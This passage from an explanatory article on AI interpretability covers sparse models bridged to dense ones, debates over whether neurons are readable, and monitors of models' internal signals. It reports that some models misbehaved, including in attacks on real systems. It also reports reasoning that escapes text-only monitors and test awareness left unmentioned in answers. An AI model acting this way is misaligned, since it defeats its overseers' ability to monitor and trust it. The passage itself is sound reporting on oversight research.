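Because sparse models require so much computation, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to interpret dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate internal signals between the two. The training aimed to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when the calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

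If the translation works, changing a readable signal in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. To test this, the team gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

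Both experiments used small models with four layers, and the team describes the results as preliminary. Rudin's objection to separate explanations also applies here, because the sparse model may behave differently from the dense one in cases where nobody has compared them. The team suggests training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a large model does.

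### Were ordinary neurons readable all along?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that dense models had never been as tangled as the field believed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now attributes the confusing neurons in early image models to flaws in the networks' design and weak tools for studying them, rather than to superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of a language model's own neurons can be as compact as circuits made of features learned by a second network.

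Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers should have looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than at what activates it. One neuron in an open model from Meta responds to both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Bible. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on both answers. It makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

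Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied an open model with 35 billion parameters, far larger than any of the sparse ones. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron signals in the part of the network they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a given neuron. This test was fairly easy because it compared activating passages with random text, which seldom resembles them.

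Within weeks, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. Someone tracing one prediction has to read the neurons that remain, so the number matters more than the share.

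If the optimists are right, researchers may be able to find readable parts without sparse models, which take a lot of compute. Readable parts would make a large model more decomposable, but it would still not be simulatable, because nobody can follow thousands of neurons through dozens of layers for every word.

### What people can see inside the strongest models

The largest AI companies have meanwhile become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but it now prioritizes work that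 can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey considers it more urgent, for practical reasons, to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal signals. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems. It also expects to learn less from what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more.

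*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating a model's internal signals into ordinary language. Two copies of a language model are trained together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the text must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff used this tool to find cases where the model's internal signals indicated that it was taking a test, although its answers never mentioned this.

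Like other post-hoc explanations, those the tool produces can be false. Training rewards a text that allows a good reconstruction even if the text is untrue, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

The strongest models of late 2026 therefore have none of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. Their developers can often identify some of the concepts active in the model, sometimes trace how it reached a particular answer, and test both kinds of finding by changing the internal signals. But they can't list everything that might influence an answer, so they can't rule out an unknown shortcut the way someone who has read three rules can. Outsiders can do this only on models whose weights are public.

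Even partial access can reveal something that a test score misses. Developers sometimes train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers, and judge the result by whether its accuracy on related questions falls. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons of open models trained this way. With most of the methods they tested, accuracy had fallen but the knowledge still appeared to be there.
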